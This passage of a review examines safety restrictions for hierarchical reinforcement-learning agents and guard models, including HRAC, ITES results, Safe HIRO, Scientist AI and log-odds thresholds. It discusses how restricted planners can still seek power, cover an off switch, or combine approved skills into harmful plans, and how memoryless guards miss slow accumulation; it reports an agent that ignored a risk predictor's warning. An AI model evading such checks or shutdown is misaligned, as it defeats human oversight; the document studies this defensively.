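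| Separate guard | Designers write a safety rule and set a risk threshold | How likely a proposal is to break the rule |

*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes early robots for which engineers gave a language model a fixed library of skills, such as moving to a named place or grabbing a named object. When asked to bring a bottle of water from the kitchen, the model arranged these skills into a plan, but it could not add new ones. An orchestrator that writes free text can give almost any instruction.

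A governing program also controls when the agent may use each skill. In a driving agent, for example, hand-written code might permit "overtake" only when the next lane is clear, and a learned executor would then steer. People can read and test the code before the car moves, but they have to anticipate the situations the car will meet.

### A distance limit leaves every outcome in reach

HRAC, the method that Srivastava and Jerath built on, penalizes the manager for choosing subgoals that the executor couldn't reach within k steps. Its developers, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adjacency-Constrained Subgoals in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, wanted faster learning and were not trying to make agents safe. They measure distance along the quickest route, so a spot just behind a wall can count as far away. The agent records which states it has reached within k steps of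 each other, and a network learns to generalize from these records. The manager then pays a penalty of

η · max(d/k − 1, 0)

where d is the distance to the subgoal in steps and η sets the size of the penalty. With k = 10, a subgoal 10 steps away costs nothing and one 14 steps away costs 0.4η.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a manager restricted to nearby subgoals can do as well as an unrestricted one. The proof assumes that actions have predictable results, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the executor always takes a shortest route. It replaces each distant subgoal with the state the executor would reach after k steps toward it, so the executor takes the same actions. When chance affects the results, the restriction can lower the manager's performance, but *Adjacency Constraint for Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves a bound on the loss.

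The theorem supports using a distance limit for efficiency, but it also means that the limit does not guard against power-seeking. If the best plan involves gathering resources, an agent following a chain of nearby subgoals will gather them just as quickly.

In one of the paper's tests, Key-Chest, an agent has to pick up a key and then open a chest in a grid of 13 by 17 cells. The manager can only choose grid positions as subgoals, not "get the key", but the agent picks up the key by walking onto its cell. Picking up the key earned its own reward of 1, and opening the chest earned 5, so the test doesn't show that the manager came to value the key as a means of opening the chest.

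### A learned cost on unsafe subgoals

Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov (2026), in *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, added safety terms to HRAC. In their method, ITES, the environment assigns a cost of 1 to every step in an unsafe state, and the agent should maximize its reward while keeping its total cost for the episode within a limit, d. The designers decide which states are unsafe, and the agent has to learn this from experience.

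A network called the cost model estimates the probability that a proposed subgoal is safe, given the agent's current observations. It learns from states the agent has visited and the costs the environment assigned to them. Unlike a yes-or-no answer, which would treat all safe positions alike, the estimated probability falls near the edge of a hazard, so the manager learns to leave a margin.

The manager learns to choose a subgoal g in state s that maximizes

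Q(s, g) − β₁ · (distance penalty) + β₂ · C(s, g) − λ · Q_c(s, g)

Q is the expected task reward, the distance penalty comes from HRAC, and C is the cost model's probability that g is safe. Gorbov and colleagues set the weights β₁ and β₂ by hand. Q_c, the high-level cost critic, estimates the cost over the rest of the episode if the manager chooses g. They added Q_c because, with the cost model alone, the manager could choose safe places that the executor had trouble reaching, such as a spot behind an obstacle.

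Each training update adds the predicted cost minus the limit, Q_c − d, to the weight λ, which cannot fall below 0. With a limit of 25, a predicted cost of 30 raises λ by 5 and a predicted cost of 20 lowers it by 5. The critic predicts only future cost, so the update does not account for cost the manager has already incurred. These terms penalize unsafe subgoals but do not forbid them, so a large enough task reward can outweigh the penalty.

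The executor has its own safety term, which discourages it from taking unsafe routes to safe subgoals. During training, a world model predicts where the executor's actions will lead after a random number of steps, and the cost model evaluates the predicted state.

### What the tests found

In two of the main tasks, the four-legged Ant robot walks through a C-shaped or W-shaped maze and incurs a cost whenever it is too close to a wall. In the third, a robot arm pushes an object to a target and incurs a cost while the object is in a hazard zone. The table compares ITES with flat methods, which have no manager. SafeDreamer, a flat method that plans with a world model, had performed best on shorter safety tasks.

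| Task | Cost limit | ITES | Most successful flat method | SafeDreamer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-shaped maze | 25 | 88% success, cost 15 | 38% success, cost 84 | 0% success, cost 13 |
| W-shaped maze | 200 | 35% success, cost 183 | 5% success, cost 154 | 0% success, cost 216 |
| Pushing | 25 | 42% success, cost 13 | 5% success, cost 55 | 0% success, cost 7 |

Some flat agents had low costs in the C-shaped maze mainly because they stood still, so a low cost is hard to interpret without the success rate.

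Flat methods lack both the hierarchy and the safety terms, so comparing ITES with them can't isolate the effect of the safety terms. Gorbov and colleagues therefore tested ITES against plain HRAC and a version of HRAC with a simpler safety penalty. All three succeeded about 90% of the time in the C-shaped maze, and the researchers report 42% fewer violations with ITES. Most of ITES's advantage in success rate over flat methods in that maze must come from having a manager, while the safety terms reduced the violations. In the pushing task, ITES also had an 18% higher success rate than plain HRAC.

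A robot can stay within the cost limit and still spend much of its time in danger. Episodes in the W-shaped maze last at most 500 steps, so an average cost of 183 means that the robot spent more than a third of its time too close to a wall. In the C-shaped maze, the cost was 15.2 ± 17.3 over five training runs. If 17.3 is a standard deviation, as in the paper's graphs, at least one run must have exceeded the limit of 25, because five costs between 0 and 25 with that average could have a standard deviation of no more than about 13. The claim that ITES consistently met the limit across runs therefore seems too strong for this maze.

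ITES didn't always have the lowest cost on shorter tasks either. In a simulated car task with a cost limit of 40, it earned a reward of 18.3 at a cost of 21.7, while SafeDreamer earned 6.6 at zero cost. Which result is better depends on whether the designer considers 40 violations acceptable.

Gorbov and colleagues also removed the safety terms one level at a time. The manager's terms reduced cost substantially. Without the executor's term, cost varied more from run to run, because the robot could enter a hazard on its way to a safe subgoal.

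### The safety layer and driving agents

*Safe Policy Exploration Improvement via Subgoals* (Angulo, Gorbov et al., 2024) describes an earlier method, Safe HIRO, which adds a safety layer to HIRO at the executor's level. A pretrained model predicts how unsafe each action the executor selects would be, and the layer replaces unsafe actions with the nearest ones predicted to be safe. This requires solving an extra optimization problem for every action. The manager can still set subgoals in a hazard zone, so the layer has to keep the executor out.

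The safety layer also needs a cost that changes smoothly, for instance with distance from a wall, so that the algorithm can calculate which small change to an action would lower it. Safe HIRO couldn't train on a cost that was either 0 or 1. In a test where a car had to drive straight at the highest permitted speed, Safe HIRO earned a reward of 216 and ITES earned 750. Safe HIRO had the better safety score, −480 against −229 on a scale where lower is safer, but it also had more information about the walls. These results come from one benchmark and have no error bars, so they are weak evidence for either method.

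Angulo and colleagues built a different system, in which subgoals guide the robot's training but the trained robot acts without them. Its collision rate averaged 3%, and it succeeded more than 80% of the time. However, this design loses one of the oversight benefits of a hierarchy, because the trained robot has no subgoals for people to inspect.

IAHRL, a 2024 system for urban driving, relies on handcrafted options. Gorbov and colleagues say it produces safe subgoals, but they couldn't run it on their tasks because its options don't fit them. A program-governed car has the same limitation, since someone must write new rules when the task changes, but its rules apply from the first day. A robot that learns to recognize hazards has to enter many of them before it can avoid them. The cost model in ITES recognized only 20% to 30% of the maze's hazardous states after 30,000 random steps, and needed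 about 500,000 training steps to become competent.

### Whether the results carry over to resources and control

The cost functions in these studies cover hazard zones, distance from walls and speed. None of the studies measured whether an agent gathered resources it didn't need or took control away from someone.

A spot next to a wall is hazardous whatever the robot's task is, but a credential is excessive only if the task doesn't require it. The cost model in ITES doesn't receive the final goal as an input, so it couldn't distinguish excessive credentials from necessary ones. A designer could add the goal as an input, but would then need labeled examples of excessive access for many tasks.

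Examples of harmful subgoals for training the cost model would be hard to collect. A robot that moves at random often bumps into walls, but an agent that acts at random will almost never acquire administrator access, so the cost model would have almost nothing to learn from. Collecting real examples would mean letting the agent do the harm. Simulated examples might help if they were realistic enough.

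A budget is also the wrong kind of limit for some harms. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish cumulative constraints, which limit a total, from instantaneous constraints, which must hold at every step. A cumulative constraint suits the energy an electric car uses before it reaches a charger, but not the covering of an off switch, because doing that once may be enough to prevent shutdown.

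However, a penalty on states might work well against slow accumulation. Suppose the state includes the agent's total access, and the manager receives a penalty of 1 after each subgoal that leaves its access more than 25% above the starting level. If every subgoal increases access by 4%, as in the previous section's example, the penalty starts at the sixth subgoal and totals 15 by the twentieth. This is a calculation, not a published result, and the penalty works only if the designers count the right kinds of access.

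One could test this in a maze that contains a key and a second robot that needs it. The first robot would receive a penalty for every step it held the key without using it for its own task. Researchers would also have to run the same manager without the penalty, because if it never takes the key unnecessarily even then, the test can't show whether the restriction works.

### How a restricted manager can still cause harm

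Restricting a planner's subgoals can remove its reason to keep options open. In the lobby example, removing two of the three outcomes behind the key made the manager more likely to finish at once. But each subgoal behind that key led to a single outcome, so removing a subgoal also removed its outcome. Most real subgoals are steps that an agent can combine in many ways.

A manager with ten approved skills can make a million different six-step plans, and checking the skills one by one is not enough to show what those plans will do. For example, a robot that is allowed to go to a place, pick up a box and put it down can cover an off switch with the box, even though nobody approved "cover the off switch". To rule this out, designers would have to find every state that some sequence of approved skills can reach, which is possible in a small grid but not in an office.

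The route to a subgoal can matter as much as the subgoal. Suppose a designer wanted to keep the Key-Chest agent from taking the key and removed the key's cell from the manager's subgoals. The manager could still choose the cell beyond it, and the executor might pick up the key on the way. Measurements of ITES show the same problem with hazards instead of keys, as cost varied more when the executor-level term was removed.

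Subgoals in a latent space are hard to restrict by meaning, because no single number in them has to represent "near a person". ITES avoids this problem because its designers choose by hand which parts of the state make up a subgoal, such as the robot's position. Gorbov and colleagues list this manual choice as a limitation, particularly for agents that work from camera images. A readable subgoal may also omit information about danger, since a position doesn't include the robot's speed or what it is carrying.

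Restrictions usually make an agent somewhat less capable. Angulo and colleagues point out that safety constraints reduce how much an agent explores, so it may never find a route to a distant goal. A list of allowed subgoals that lacks a necessary skill can make the task impossible, and it could encourage an executor to improvise, as some agents in *Instrumental Choices* did when the official route was blocked. Designers could reduce this risk by always including a subgoal for reporting that the agent is stuck, a measure that helped in that study.

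### Rules at several levels

Kim and colleagues propose two gates for robots that use large pretrained models. A decision gate screens the plan and sends it back for replanning if it looks unsafe. An action gate then checks each motor command against physical limits and can override it. Either gate alone would miss some dangers. A collision filter can't detect when handing someone a knife is dangerous, and a language model that can assess the situation may be too slow to stop a moving arm.

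The architecture is a proposal from a position paper. The ITES experiment gives it some support, since safety terms at both levels worked better than terms at only one. Both gates could still miss a harmful combination of individually acceptable plans unless the decision gate also had a record of earlier plans and their results.

*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) describes a guard that considers a whole interaction. One model proposes what to do next, and an observer model checks the proposal against rules that people can change without retraining the first model. The researchers used the guard for small talk, autism therapy at home and calming students in schools. They don't claim a formal guarantee, and they designed it for conversations rather than subgoals, but their work shows that people can build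 and deploy such a system.

### Fixed costs and guards that estimate harm

Yann LeCun has proposed building part of an agent's objective into its architecture. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (Dawid and LeCun, 2023) describes two cost modules. The intrinsic cost is hard-wired, so training can't change it. A trainable critic predicts future values of the intrinsic cost, and the agent plans actions that keep the expected cost low. ITES similarly has a fixed cost from the environment and a critic that learns to predict it.

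A fixed cost would stop an agent from learning to disregard a safety rule, but somebody still has to choose the right rule. Dawid and LeCun say that the intrinsic cost would model basic needs such as pain and hunger. A robot with a built-in cost for hunger would always have a reason to secure energy, the kind of instrumental subgoal that a restriction should limit. The critic can also be wrong, and a planner that searches for low predicted cost may find the critic's errors, as Hi-LeWM's search found errors in its world model.

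Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a separate guard called Scientist AI. It would learn to explain data and estimate probabilities, with no goals of its own to pursue in the world. It would check another system's proposals in three steps:

1. It works out the plausible interpretations of a safety rule.
2. It estimates the probability that the proposed action breaks at least one of them.
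3. If the probability is above a threshold, it rejects the action.

Suppose a rule forbids taking resources that belong to others, and a manager proposes to borrow 500 credits from another team. The rule could mean that borrowing is fine if the team gets the credits back, or that it requires permission first. The guard would reject the transfer if the second interpretation was plausible and permission was probably missing. A fixed list of subgoals doesn't allow this kind of judgment, because "transfer credits" is either on the list or not.

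Bengio and colleagues also want Scientist AI to keep no memory between queries, so that it can't develop hidden goals over time. But a guard without memory can't detect that an agent has been gathering access for days unless each query includes the total access gathered so far.

A later paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), defines a more precise threshold. The guard withholds an output if it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least α compared with abstaining, where the odds are the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. The paper proves upper bounds on the chance that training produces a predictor that is dangerous even with this guard.

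The choice of α matters a great deal if a manager makes many decisions. Suppose each subgoal raises the odds of harm by 4%, which adds 0.039 to their logarithm. A guard with α = 0.05 would allow every subgoal, and after 20 of them the odds would be 2.19 times as high. To keep the total increase over 20 subgoals below 25%, α would have to be about 0.011. The paper has a separate limit for the whole system, and designers would need to set α based on that limit and the expected number of decisions.

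Scientist AI is also still a proposal. Bengio and colleagues say more research is needed to find out whether such a guard would guarantee safety, especially against an agent that hides its goals. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining it with independent verification and other controls.

A guard must also be able to block an action. In a case from *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026), an agent handling an appeal to restore a video queried a risk predictor about the dispute it planned to file. The output gave a risk of zero but included advice that the agent devise a safer action itself. The agent took the zero as confirmation that it had met all the conditions and went ahead with the original dispute. One case doesn't show how often this happens. A guard that could block actions would have prevented the agent from ignoring a warning, but it would still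 have allowed this action because the estimated risk was zero.
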